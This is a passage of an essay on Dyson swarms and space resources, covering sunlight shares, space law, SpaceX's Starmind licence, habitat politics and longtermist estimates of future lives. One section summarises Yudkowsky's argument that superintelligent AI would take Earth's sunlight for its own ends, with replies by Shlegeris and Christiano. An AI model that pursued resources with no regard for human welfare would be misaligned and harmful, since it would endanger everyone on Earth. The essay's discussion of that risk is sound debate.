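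Enforcement looks physically possible within one planetary system, because signals cross it in hours and large collectors would be hard to hide. The society wouldn't need to prevent every breach, as long as it noticed in time. A group that broke the rules and grew 1 percent a year would need some 3,000 years to surround the star, but one whose factories doubled every year would need only 44. A society with such factories would have to watch everyone able to build one, and act within a few decades.

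Other stars are much harder to police. If a settlement of 10,000 people 100 light years away starts growing by 1 percent a year, the news takes a century to reach the home world. An expedition at a tenth of the speed of light then takes another thousand years to get there, by which time the settlers number more than 500 million. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses McInnes's suggestion that a civilisation could let its frontier grow exponentially but enforce limits in the settled regions behind it. If those limits were low enough, it could settle the whole Galaxy without ever building a swarm. But each settlement would have to keep enforcing the limit after its founders were dead, with its home world too far away to help. A civilisation determined to stay small would therefore have good reason never to settle another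 star.

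## Who would control the sunlight and the planets that are taken apart?

Everybody on the Earth has an interest in where a swarm's builders put their collectors, because the Earth needs some of the same sunlight. It doesn't need much. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius R at a distance d, so its share of the Sun's output is

πR² / 4πd² = (6,371 km)² / (4 × (149.6 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

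A builder who left that share alone would keep 99.99999995 percent of the light.

### A gap for the Earth

Sparing the Earth would mean letting through more sunlight than the Earth receives, because the Sun is not a point. Any collector that passes in front of the Sun's disc, as seen from the Earth, blocks some of the Earth's light. If the swarm orbited at 0.4 AU, close to Mercury's orbit, it would need a gap about 840,000 kilometres across. The gap would let through 1.2 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's output, which is 27,000 times the Earth's share, though collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed the Earth.

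The gap would also have to follow the Earth round the Sun. A collector orbiting in the same plane as the Earth would cross the gap about every four months, and could turn edge-on to the Sun for the roughly seven hours each crossing took.

If the builders let a Dyson swarm block 1 percent of the Earth's sunlight, the planet would cool by about a quarter of a percent, because its temperature varies as the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs. That is about 0.6 K at its radiating temperature of 255 K and 0.7 K at the surface. Climate feedbacks would increase the surface cooling to nearly 2 K. The world was about 6 K colder at the depth of the last ice age than before industrialisation, so losing 3 or 4 percent of the sunlight would be a catastrophe.

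This assumes that the missing energy never arrives in another form. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit turn sunlight into waste heat, and if they radiate it evenly, the Earth gets its usual share as infrared light. The Earth reflects nearly a third of sunlight but very little infrared, so replacing 1 percent of its sunlight with infrared could warm it slightly. A complete swarm at 0.4 AU might therefore leave the Earth unfrozen but permanently dark, and plants cannot live on infrared light of that wavelength. If the builders beamed the energy elsewhere, or used mirrors to send the light elsewhere, the Earth would cool.

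Collectors outside the Earth's orbit would warm the planet, because they would radiate heat towards it without blocking any of its sunlight. A complete black sphere at 2.13 AU would settle at 270 K and warm the Earth's surface by about 65 K. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), the German solar researcher Ian Marius Peters concluded that a partial sphere of silicon cells at that distance could supply about 4 percent of the Sun's output and warm the Earth by less than 3 K.

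Peters's figure of 3 K must depend heavily on the direction in which the panels radiate their heat. At 2.13 AU each square metre of panel receives 300 watts of sunlight. If panels covering a tenth of the sky gave off all of that as heat, equally from both faces, the Earth would receive an extra 15 watts per square metre and warm by about 4 K before feedbacks. Panels that radiated mostly outwards would warm it much less. Even 3 K would be a serious change of climate, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause.

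### Would the builders bother?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, expects AI systems far more capable than people to build swarms for purposes of their own. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he argued that Earth's tiny share of the Sun's light doesn't guarantee that they would spare it. He compared that share to 77 dollars out of the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who was then worth about 170 billion dollars. Arnault doesn't send 77 dollars to everyone who would like it, because he would need a reason other than the sum being small.

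Yudkowsky also rejected the hope that people could pay for their sunlight by trading. The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. But the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but most of them were sent to slaughter. The stronger party may also gain more by taking the weaker party's land and materials than by trading.

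Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that this argument rules out only trade as a reason for AI systems to spare people, and that they might have another. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had already argued that sparing people would take so few resources that even a very slight concern for them would be enough.

Christiano's reply is strong, but it depends on the concern existing and being for people's actual welfare. Humans care a little about other species and still exterminate many of them, often because the people who clear a forest are not the people who care about its birds. Sparing Earth's sunlight is also a larger sacrifice than it looks. Scaled to Arnault's fortune, the gap needed at 0.4 AU would come to about 2 million dollars, unless other collectors recovered the light that missed Earth.

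Human builders would have far better reasons to leave a gap, since they would have relatives on Earth, but they would find it hard to coordinate. In a swarm with thousands of owners, each would gain a little by keeping its collectors working as they passed between the Sun and the Earth, instead of turning them edge-on, and the Earth would lose sunlight.

### What the law allows

No treaty gives anyone a right to sunlight. The basic treaty on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined. Article I lets all countries use space freely and gives them free access to every part of a celestial body. Article II bars countries from appropriating space or a celestial body "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The treaty also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

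Lawyers disagree about whether a miner in space can own what he digs up. Those who say he can compare it to fishing, because nobody owns the high seas but a fisherman owns his catch. They also cite the Moon rocks that the American and Soviet governments brought home and treated as their own. Sotheby's sold three small Soviet ones in 1993. Their opponents answer that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation by "any other means" is broad enough to cover using a place up.

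In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they recover in space, subject to the country's international obligations. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The main international support for these laws is the Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020. The accords affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". More than fifty countries have now signed them, but Russia and China have not.

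The Moon Agreement of 1979, by contrast, makes the natural resources of the Solar System beyond the Earth the "common heritage of mankind". Its parties agreed to set up an international system for sharing the benefits once mining became practical. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and Russia, China and the United States do not.

None of these texts deals with the consumption of a whole planet. The fishing argument covers each shipload from Mercury, but fishing leaves the high seas in place, while taking Mercury apart would leave nothing for other countries to use or visit. It is hard to see how that differs from appropriation, whatever the owners call it. The Artemis signatories agreed on activities on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, but not on Mercury. The American law covers Mercury but doesn't limit how much can be taken.

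The question of who controls a body that is taken apart will probably come up first with a small asteroid, which a single mine could use up entirely. A working group of the United Nations committee on outer space has been drafting principles on space resources since 2022. Any party to the Outer Space Treaty can leave it on one year's notice, about the time a very fast-growing industry would take to double in size.

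In 2019 the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed that people should use no more than an eighth of the Solar System's materials and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose an eighth because exponentially growing use would go from there to the whole in three doublings, and people would need that time to slow down. If the limit applied to each planet separately, swarm builders could still take 4.1 × 10²² kilograms from Mercury, nearly enough for a complete swarm at 0.4 AU with a mass of 1 kilogram per square metre.

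### A licence for a million satellites

Governments have already had to decide on a far smaller proposal of this kind. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, licensed the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites. The constellation, called Starmind, would run AI computers on sunlight in orbits 500 to 1,002 kilometres above the Earth.

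SpaceX linked the plan to Dyson spheres. In a February notice inviting comments, the FCC (2026) quoted the company's description of the plan as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the whole output of its star. *« Civilisation de Kardachev de type II »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the regulator itself took up the idea when it approved the licence. The FCC's legal finding, quoted in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026), was that the project serves the public interest because it "advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence".

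As steps towards a star's full output go, it is a very small one. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. If each had 350 square metres of panels that turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, it would produce about 120 kilowatts, and a million of them about 120 gigawatts. That is close to the 100 gigawatts that SpaceX hopes to add each year. As a share of the Sun's output, 100 gigawatts is

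10¹¹ W / 3.8 × 10²⁶ W ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶

or one part in nearly four million billion. It is also about half a percent of the power humanity uses now. Adding 100 gigawatts every year would take 275,000 times the age of the universe to reach the Sun's whole output, while doubling the constellation every year would take 52 years. The panels would shade the Earth by less than three parts in a million.

Even this much may never be launched. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal would need thousands of launches a year, but regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches of its Starship rocket. Canales also reviewed four independent cost models, and in all of them computing costs more in orbit than on the ground, from about 1.5 times as much to more than 3 times. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the gap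 in launches comes largely from SpaceX's own figures.

The FCC set light conditions on SpaceX. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The FCC did not require a bond. It accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres, although the company intends to put nearly all of them higher. It put off deciding whether SpaceX could leave dead satellites in high orbits or in orbits around the Sun.

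Astronomers, rival companies and environmental groups objected. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and warned that a million bright satellites would damage astronomy. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, had asked for a review of pollution from launches and from satellites burning up in the atmosphere. Grossman (2026) reports in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* that the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of ignoring the environmental effects. Boucher (2026) notes in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* that the first satellites would fly just below Canadian ones.

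SpaceX replied in March that the system would meet surging demand for AI computing (*Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*, 2026). The FCC denied the petitions against the licence and ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment lie outside its jurisdiction. The astronomers argue that the FCC should consider those effects because no other licensing agency can, which seems fair.

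The lawyer Gregory Radisic makes a wider version of the same complaint in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the United States is responsible for what SpaceX does and must have "due regard" for other countries. Radisic thinks decisions with global consequences need international coordination and perhaps new rules, because room in low orbits is limited and everyone else will have to steer around the satellites. A swarm would raise the same issue on a much larger scale. If one country's regulator can license a million satellites after checking mainly for radio interference, nothing in that procedure would obviously prevent it from licensing a billion.

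The licence doesn't give SpaceX sole use of orbit. The FCC is still reviewing other companies' applications, and China plans computing satellites of its own. But Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, already controls about two-thirds of all working satellites. The company also clearly values being early, since it asked the FCC to waive its usual procedure of considering rival applications together, arguing that the public would benefit sooner.

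### What a head start is worth

Being early matters much more when industry grows quickly. Suppose two rivals build collectors from the same starting size and at the same rate of growth, but one begins h years before the other. If capacity doubles every D years, the leader is always ahead by a factor of 2^(h/D). When the sunlight runs out, the leader's share is

2^(h/D) / (1 + 2^(h/D))

| Growth | 1-year lead | 5-year lead | 10-year lead |
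|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 50.2% | 51% | 52% |
| Doubling every 3 years | 56% | 76% | 91% |
| Doubling every year | 67% | 97% | 99.9% |

A decade's lead in building a swarm would hardly matter at the growth rate Dyson assumed, but at the rate some forecasters expect from automated factories, it would decide who owned practically all the light. Rivals would also have little time to react, because a swarm that doubles every year goes from covering a thousandth of the Sun to covering all of it in ten years.

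This worries some researchers who study fast economic growth. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued that if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a leading country could keep pulling further ahead without attacking anybody. The table leaves this effect out because it gives both rivals the same steady growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists control of space resources among the decisions that very rapid progress could force on governments before they are ready.

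A large swarm would also be a weapon. Collectors that caught a billionth of the Sun's light would receive twice as much power as Earth does. From 1 AU away, a laser with a mirror a kilometre wide could in principle focus some of that power on a spot about 150 metres across.

A lead may not last, because technology leaks. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. But if capacity doubles every year, a four-year lead still gives the leader 94 percent of the light, so rivals would have to copy the technology within months to stay roughly equal. Control of scarce places may matter more than copying. If the leader mined Mercury, a rival could still use the asteroids, whose combined mass is enough for a complete swarm of light collectors.

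A better reason is that a full swarm is prone to chain collisions, so even a weak rival could threaten to wreck it by throwing gravel into its orbits. The owners would have a strong motive either to share or to stop anyone else from launching anything. Their choice would probably depend on how early they had to make it. Rivals who each hold a tenth of the machinery can bargain over the rest, but a rival with a thousandth would mostly depend on the owners' goodwill.

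### War between habitats

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes the broadest case against expansion into space in *Dark Skies* (2020). He thinks space technology has a worse record than enthusiasts admit, because the most consequential example so far is the ballistic missile, which let nuclear powers strike across the world in half an hour. Enthusiasts usually present rockets as a way to escape the dangers of the Earth.

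Deudney expects settlement to make matters worse. People who can steer asteroids away from the Earth can also steer them towards it. A rocky asteroid one kilometre wide, hitting the Earth at 20 kilometres per second, would release about 67,000 megatons of energy, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons. Swarm builders would need to move material on this scale routinely. He also thinks that settlers on different worlds would grow apart in culture and eventually in biology, that no common government could restrain them, and that the harsh conditions would favour authoritarian rule inside each settlement. He would limit space activity to what helps the Earth, such as monitoring the climate and verifying arms control, and give up colonisation for the foreseeable future.

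His argument applies less well to a swarm around one star than to scattered planets. A signal takes about 17 minutes to cross a swarm 2 AU wide, so a message and its reply take about half an hour. Governments ran empires for centuries with letters that took months, so a single authority could feasibly govern the whole swarm. That makes anarchy less likely and tyranny more likely. The delay would still matter in a crisis. A laser beam arrives as soon as any news of it, so a government on the far side of the Sun could not order a defence in time and would have to leave the decision to local commanders or machines.

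Defenders of settlement see dispersal as insurance. If 100 self-sufficient habitats each had a 10 percent chance of dying out in a century, and the disasters were unrelated, the chance of losing them all would be one in 10¹⁰⁰. But if there were also a 1 percent chance of a disaster that reached every habitat, such as a general war, the chance of losing them all would be 1 percent, however many habitats there were. Dispersal protects people very well against asteroids and plagues, but much less against the dangers Deudney has in mind. It makes people safer overall only if it removes more risk than the new weapons and rivalries add, and nobody can estimate either amount with any confidence.

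O'Neill, who designed the best-known spinning habitats, was more hopeful. He expected cheap land and energy to remove some of the causes of war, and thought that many small communities could try out different forms of government. Unlike a country, an unhappy community in a free-flying habitat could in principle move. But it would have to take its industry with it, and the owners of a full swarm might not let it pass.

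### Who controls the air

Inside a habitat, the balance of power depends on who controls the machinery that keeps people alive. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has worked on this since 2008, most fully in *Interplanetary Liberty* (2022). No government on Earth can turn off the air, but in space somebody has to make it, and whoever does can threaten everyone who breathes it. Residents can't run away, because the outside would kill them. Fear of sabotage would also give even a well-meaning government a good excuse for surveillance and make protest look like a danger to the community.

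Cockell thinks designers and lawmakers can build liberty into space settlements, mostly by making sure that no single body controls anything essential. A settlement could have several independent oxygen producers with spare capacity, as well as a free press and ordinary constitutional limits on its rulers.

A larger habitat also gives its residents more time if someone cuts off their air supply. In a small base with 100 cubic metres of air per person, breathing alone would raise carbon dioxide to a dangerous 3 percent in about five days if the machines stopped. The wheel that the 1975 NASA and Stanford group designed for 10,000 people has nearly 7,000 cubic metres per person, so the same rise would take about a year, long enough for residents to organise or repair the plant themselves. Cutting off electricity or cooling would be a quicker way to coerce them, and in a swarm of linked habitats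 the power supplier might be a company on the other side of the Sun.

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith began as enthusiasts for space settlement but reach a more sceptical conclusion in *A City on Mars* (2023). They doubt that anyone knows enough to raise children in space, because there is almost no research on pregnancy or growth in low gravity. They compare early settlements to mining company towns, where the employer also owned the houses and the shop, so a worker who lost his job lost his home and his access to the shop too. They also expect governments to quarrel over the few good sites on the Moon, and see no reason to think that settlement would make war less likely. They recommend doing the biological research and improving the law first, then settling on a large scale if the results are good.

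Their objections are strongest against small settlements in the next few decades, the kind they wrote about. A habitat for a million people, with competing suppliers and several places to move to, would be more like a city than a company town. But every large habitat has to start small or depend on outsiders to build it, and its founders' habits could last.

A swarm of collectors without residents would avoid all these problems, since nobody would live there to need air, raise children or give consent. Automated factories could build it with very few people. Ordinary governments depend on large numbers of workers and taxpayers, who can strike or refuse to pay. The owners of an automated swarm would depend on hardly anybody, so their power would be much harder to check than that of a habitat's air supplier, who has to live among the customers.

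## What does the prospect imply for choices made today?

Whoever controlled a swarm would also decide how many people lived in it, and some philosophers think that number matters more than anything else about megastructures. If the Solar System can hold a billion times as many people as the Earth, most of the people who ever live may live there. A tiny increase in the chance of reaching that future could do more good than almost anything else people do now. This is one of the main arguments for longtermism, the view that the far future should count heavily in decisions made today.

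### Bostrom's estimates

The best-known version comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, to contain 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, and he put a human brain at 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore run

10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵

simulated people, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If each of them lived for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would cost 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also made an estimate without simulated people. At ten billion people per star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and delay would cost about 10¹⁴ lives a second.

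The smaller estimate allows about one Earth's population per star, so it needs no megastructures. The larger one depends on capturing starlight for computing. At Landauer's limit, the Sun's output could power about 130,000 bit erasures per operation, so the estimate is physically possible. With present chips, it could power only about ten. The larger estimate also assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences, which many philosophers doubt.

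The numbers sound like a reason to hurry, but Bostrom concluded the opposite. Suppose the settled future lasts T years. A delay of d years loses a share d/T of it, while cutting the risk that it never happens by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it. The two are equal when

d = T / 100

Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if a settled civilisation lasted only one billion years, raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. No policy could realistically change the date of settlement by more than decades. Bostrom therefore advised utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, to maximise the chance that settlement eventually happens rather than its speed.

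Later estimates of the physical losses from delay support him. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe carries about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range each year. The Sun uses up its remaining hydrogen at about the same rate, so waiting a thousand years would waste about one five-millionth of each.

### A worked example

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers then at Oxford, later estimated that the Solar System could support 10¹⁹ lives a century. Housing that many people in wheels like the one NASA and Stanford designed would take about all the material in the four rocky planets, including the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the population would last 10 billion years, which gives a total of 10²⁷ lives. The Sun has about half that long left unless somebody removes gas from it. For the Milky Way, they estimated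 10³⁶ lives.

Multiplying population by time gives the size of the future if everything goes well. To see what the prospect is worth today, suppose that the Earth supports v lives a century and that humanity has a constant chance r of dying out in each century. Suppose also that, if humanity survives for n centuries, there is a chance q that it will by then have built a swarm that supports V lives a century. If humanity gets through this century, the expected number of lives, counting this century's, is

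[v + qV(1 − r)ⁿ] / r

An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by fr. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain:

f × [v + qV(1 − r)ⁿ]

The table uses 10 billion lives a century on the Earth and 10¹⁹ a century in the swarm. The action it considers removes a millionth of this century's risk. The swarm takes 3,000 years to build, as it would at the growth rate Dyson assumed. The three levels of risk equal about 0.22, 0.01 and 0.001 percent a year.

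| Chance that survivors build a swarm | Lives gained at 20% risk a century | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 12 billion | 7.4 trillion | 9.7 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 million | 7.4 billion | 9.7 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 10,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Without a swarm, the action is worth 10,000 lives whatever the level of risk. Good charities can save a life from malaria for about 5,000 dollars, so the action would be as good a use of money as malaria nets if it cost 50 million dollars. If a swarm were certain and the risk were 1 percent a century, it would be worth paying about 300 times the world's annual output for the action.

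High risk matters mainly because it leaves a civilisation little chance of surviving until the swarm is finished. If automated factories built the swarm within a century, the gain at 20 percent risk would rise from 12 billion lives to 8 trillion.

### If the danger never goes away

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives make a better world, but he thinks longtermists overstate the numbers. One calculation he criticises is Bostrom's from 2013, in which a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would make 10¹⁶ lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

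Thorstad replies that humanity would have to survive every century along the way. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent, so the supposedly tiny improvement would have to make the risk in every century about a hundred thousand times lower than that.

He recalculated Greaves and MacAskill's totals with a constant risk of extinction in every century.

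| Where people live | Total without extinction | 20% risk a century | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

These corrections reduce the estimate by many orders of magnitude, but a settled Solar System still has about a billion times as many expected lives as the Earth at every level of risk.

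Thorstad also doubts that people would fill the space. He cites the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculated that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. Groups with many children could reverse the decline, but he points out that fertility is falling in those groups too and that children only partly inherit their parents' habits. This is a good reason to doubt that a swarm would be full of people, but it applies much less to simulated minds, which could copy themselves and which Thorstad leaves out.

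The speed of settlement also matters. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared two ways of spending a million dollars, one that reliably buys 10,000 years of healthy life and one that slightly lowers the risk of extinction. Assuming that people would spread between the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, he found that lowering the risk was better only if the long-run risk was below about 1.3 percent a century. Thorstad added the assumption that settlers would spend a thousand years developing each new world before moving on, which lowered the threshold to about 0.15 percent. But Tarsney gave each star only a twentieth of the value of the present Earth, and a swarm at each star would raise the threshold a great deal.

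Longtermists have two main replies. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that Thorstad's corrections do not greatly weaken the longtermist case, using figures as high as 10⁵² future people. A commenter on the forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* objected that Thorstad had found no mistakes in moral mathematics, only three debatable assumptions about risk and population.

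The commenter is right, and uncertainty about those assumptions helps the longtermists. Suppose somebody is 99 percent sure that the risk will stay at 1 percent a century for ever, and gives a 1 percent chance to its falling to one in a million. For a settled Solar System, the likely case contributes about 10²¹ expected lives. The unlikely one contributes

0.01 × 10¹⁹ × 10⁶ = 10²³

or a hundred times more. The expected total therefore depends almost entirely on how likely it is that humanity will one day become very safe.

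Settling space might make a civilisation safer by ensuring that no local disaster could kill everybody, but JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that it would eventually make the civilisation less safe, because some conceivable disasters could destroy a whole galaxy. Examples are runaway self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space itself that would spread at nearly the speed of light. If ten billion settlements each had a one in a billion chance per century of causing such a disaster, the chance of surviving a century would be about 1 in 22,000. The same calculation would apply to a swarm with that many independent habitats. Nobody knows whether anyone could cause vacuum decay, but the calculation shows that dispersal does not guarantee a low long-run risk.

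### Are more happy people better?

All of these calculations count an extra happy life as a gain. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this in 1973, arguing that people should make others happy but need not create more happy people. If he was right, failing to build a swarm is no loss, because the people who would have lived there never exist to miss it. Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people alive today. Bostrom replied that even utilitarians who count only existing people have some reason to care about settling space, because new technology might let some people alive today live long enough to benefit.

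On Narveson's view, if a habitat has room for one more person, adding someone with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, and neither does adding the same person with an excellent life. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", then the two additions are equally good, which is absurd. Defenders can answer that a world with the extra person and one without cannot be ranked. That avoids the contradiction, but it gives no guidance on how large a swarm should be.

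The rocky planets could house about ten times as many people in crowded wheels as in Janhunen's roomy cylinders. Anyone who judges futures by total well-being must prefer the wheels if life in them is more than a tenth as good. They must also prefer a population whose lives were barely worth living, if it were large enough, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

Suffering is a more serious objection, because a larger population multiplies misery as well as happiness. If a share s of lives are miserable, and each of those outweighs w good lives, the total is positive only if

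s < 1 / (1 + w)

The formula does not include the size of the population. If one miserable life outweighs 99 good ones, a settled Solar System where more than 1 percent of lives are miserable would be worse than an empty one, by an amount that grows with the population. Anyone who thinks that miserable lives count against a swarm but happy ones don't count in its favour must prefer the empty Solar System if even one life would be miserable.

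The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that a settled cosmos would probably contain a lot of suffering, because distant settlers would be heavily armed strangers with no common government, much as Deudney fears. The philosopher Caleb argues in a 2026 book, *The Case Against The Stars*, that nobody should start irreversible settlement until someone has demonstrated reliable limits on suffering. His examples of irreversible settlement include independent colonies that can found more colonies, and probes that carry microbes to other stars.

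This objection requires only enough doubt about whether the future will be mostly good or mostly bad. It is weaker for a swarm around one star, which one government could feasibly police, than for settlements light years apart.

### Fantasy and tiny probabilities

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the American science writer Adam Becker argues that the futures popular in Silicon Valley, with space empires and endless growth, are implausible, distract from present problems and flatter the rich people who promote them. Even the first steps are hard, since a small lunar city would use up the Moon's accessible water in about a decade, according to Elvis (2026) in *No cities on the moon*.

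"Fantasy" seems a fair word for most of the dates people give for megastructures, and for the idea that somebody already knows how to build one. It is too strong a word for a swarm of light collectors, which physics allows. Even if Becker's criticism cuts the chance of a swarm to one in a thousand, at a risk of 1 percent a century the gain in the first table is still hundreds of thousands of times larger than it would be without a swarm.

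That result makes many people suspicious of the method. With 10⁵² possible people at stake, even a one in 10³⁰ chance of saving them is worth 10²² expected lives, so any far-fetched scenario involving enough lives would outweigh every ordinary duty. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Some, including Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, answer that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. But if ten million people each ignore a one in ten million risk of killing a stranger, they will kill one stranger on average. Anyone who proposes ignoring small risks therefore has to explain which ones should be added together first.

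There is also a practical objection. Nobody can tell a one in a billion chance of a swarm from a one in a trillion chance, yet the expected value differs by a factor of a thousand. An action that might help the far future might also harm it, for example by speeding up a dangerous technology, and when the chances are this small there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

The basic case for reducing the risk of extinction doesn't depend on megastructures. Ord puts the risk this century at one in six, and cutting it by a hundredth of its value would save about 14 million of the people now alive, on average. The prospect of megastructures matters more for how much people should sacrifice beyond what that case justifies, and for decisions that would use up the Solar System.

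### Four possible goals

The most modest goal is a stable Earth. A steady population of ten billion, over the billion years or so that the planet may stay habitable, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives, about a million times the number of people born so far. Staying on Earth keeps almost every other option open, because later generations could still build in space. But it leaves everybody exposed to the same disasters, and somebody would have to keep restraining groups that wanted to expand.

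Many independent habitats would protect people against local disasters. At 1,000 tonnes per resident, the asteroid belt has enough material for about 2 × 10¹⁵ people, nearly 300,000 times the present population, without using any from the planets. But the habitats' independence would also make it hard to stop any of them from building weapons or mistreating its residents.

A full swarm of habitats could hold several thousand times more people again, but only by taking planets apart, which nobody could undo. Anyone who values every extra life equally will always prefer the full swarm. Someone who cares more about safety or variety could get most of what they want from the asteroids. The asteroids could also supply a swarm of computers, which needs far less matter than one of habitats, so even the enormous numbers of simulated people don't require dismantling a planet, though they do require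 most of the sunlight.

The fourth possibility is to pause before doing anything irreversible and decide later. The sunlight wasted and galaxies lost in the meantime would be a tiny loss. The main loss would come from the risk of extinction during the wait, if settlement would have ended that risk. If the risk is 1 percent a century, a hundred-year pause would lose about 1 percent of the expected value of the future. The pause would be worthwhile if it made that future more than about 1 percent better, which seems a modest requirement for a century of thought. A thousand-year pause would need an improvement of about 11 percent.

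Longtermists often call such a pause a long reflection. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* argues for holding one before anyone takes over space. Andrew Kao suggests that people could reflect during the long journeys to other stars instead, but departure may be irreversible. Armstrong and Sandberg designed probes that would carry a 30-gram self-copying machine at 50 to 99 percent of the speed of light, and only a faster probe could catch one. A finished swarm could supply the energy for all the launches within hours, so the reflection should come before the swarm exists.

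### Proposals to wait

Elvis and Milligan, who proposed the limit of an eighth, estimated in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) when people would reach it. If the space economy grew by 3.5 percent a year, as the use of iron has since the Industrial Revolution, people would reach the limit after 400 years and use up everything 60 years later. If it doubled every year, they would reach the limit after about 20 years and use up everything three years later.

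In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes acting before that kind of growth starts, by delaying large-scale space mining and settlement through a treaty or the example of leading countries. The limits could take effect only once a condition was met, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. If it then doubled every year, it would match the Earth's present economy within seven years, so governments would have to agree on the rules before the limits took effect.

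He also wants new space laws to expire unless governments renew them. His precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with temporary agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join because the American-led arrangement was not final.

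MacAskill thinks the world will probably not delay, and that the default is "seizers keepers", where whoever takes the resources first holds them indefinitely. Each country would fear that a rival might break an agreement to delay. But he argues that countries could watch each other's industry and retaliate, so cooperation might last. Power stations and launches are hard to hide, though if capacity doubled every year, other countries would have to respond to a violation within months. Politicians are also moving away from cooperation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The NASA Authorization Act of 2026* describes America as in a space race with China.

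A more detailed plan appears in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligent AI until 2040. The researchers present it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a supplement suggests releasing a tenth of space resources at first, another tenth after a century and another after a thousand years. People could sell their claims after a waiting period, and a tenth would go to people who had behaved altruistically.

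*Contra AI 2040* objects that the rich would buy up people's claims to the stars, as happened in Russia in the 1990s, when ordinary people sold their shares in state companies cheaply. People who run on computers could use energy to live longer, so someone with a thousand times less energy would die far sooner. The essay proposes either banning the sale of shares or giving out only the stars within 1,000 light years now and each further shell later. Commenters replied that people could copy themselves to get a larger share.

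Releasing space in shells would leave more than 99.9 percent of the Galaxy's stars for later generations. But the first shell contains the Sun, and whoever controlled the Sun's output would be in the best position to take the rest. Releasing a tenth at a time has a similar weakness, because industry that doubled every year could go from using a tenth to using everything in less than four years. Either plan would work only if someone were strong enough to enforce it.

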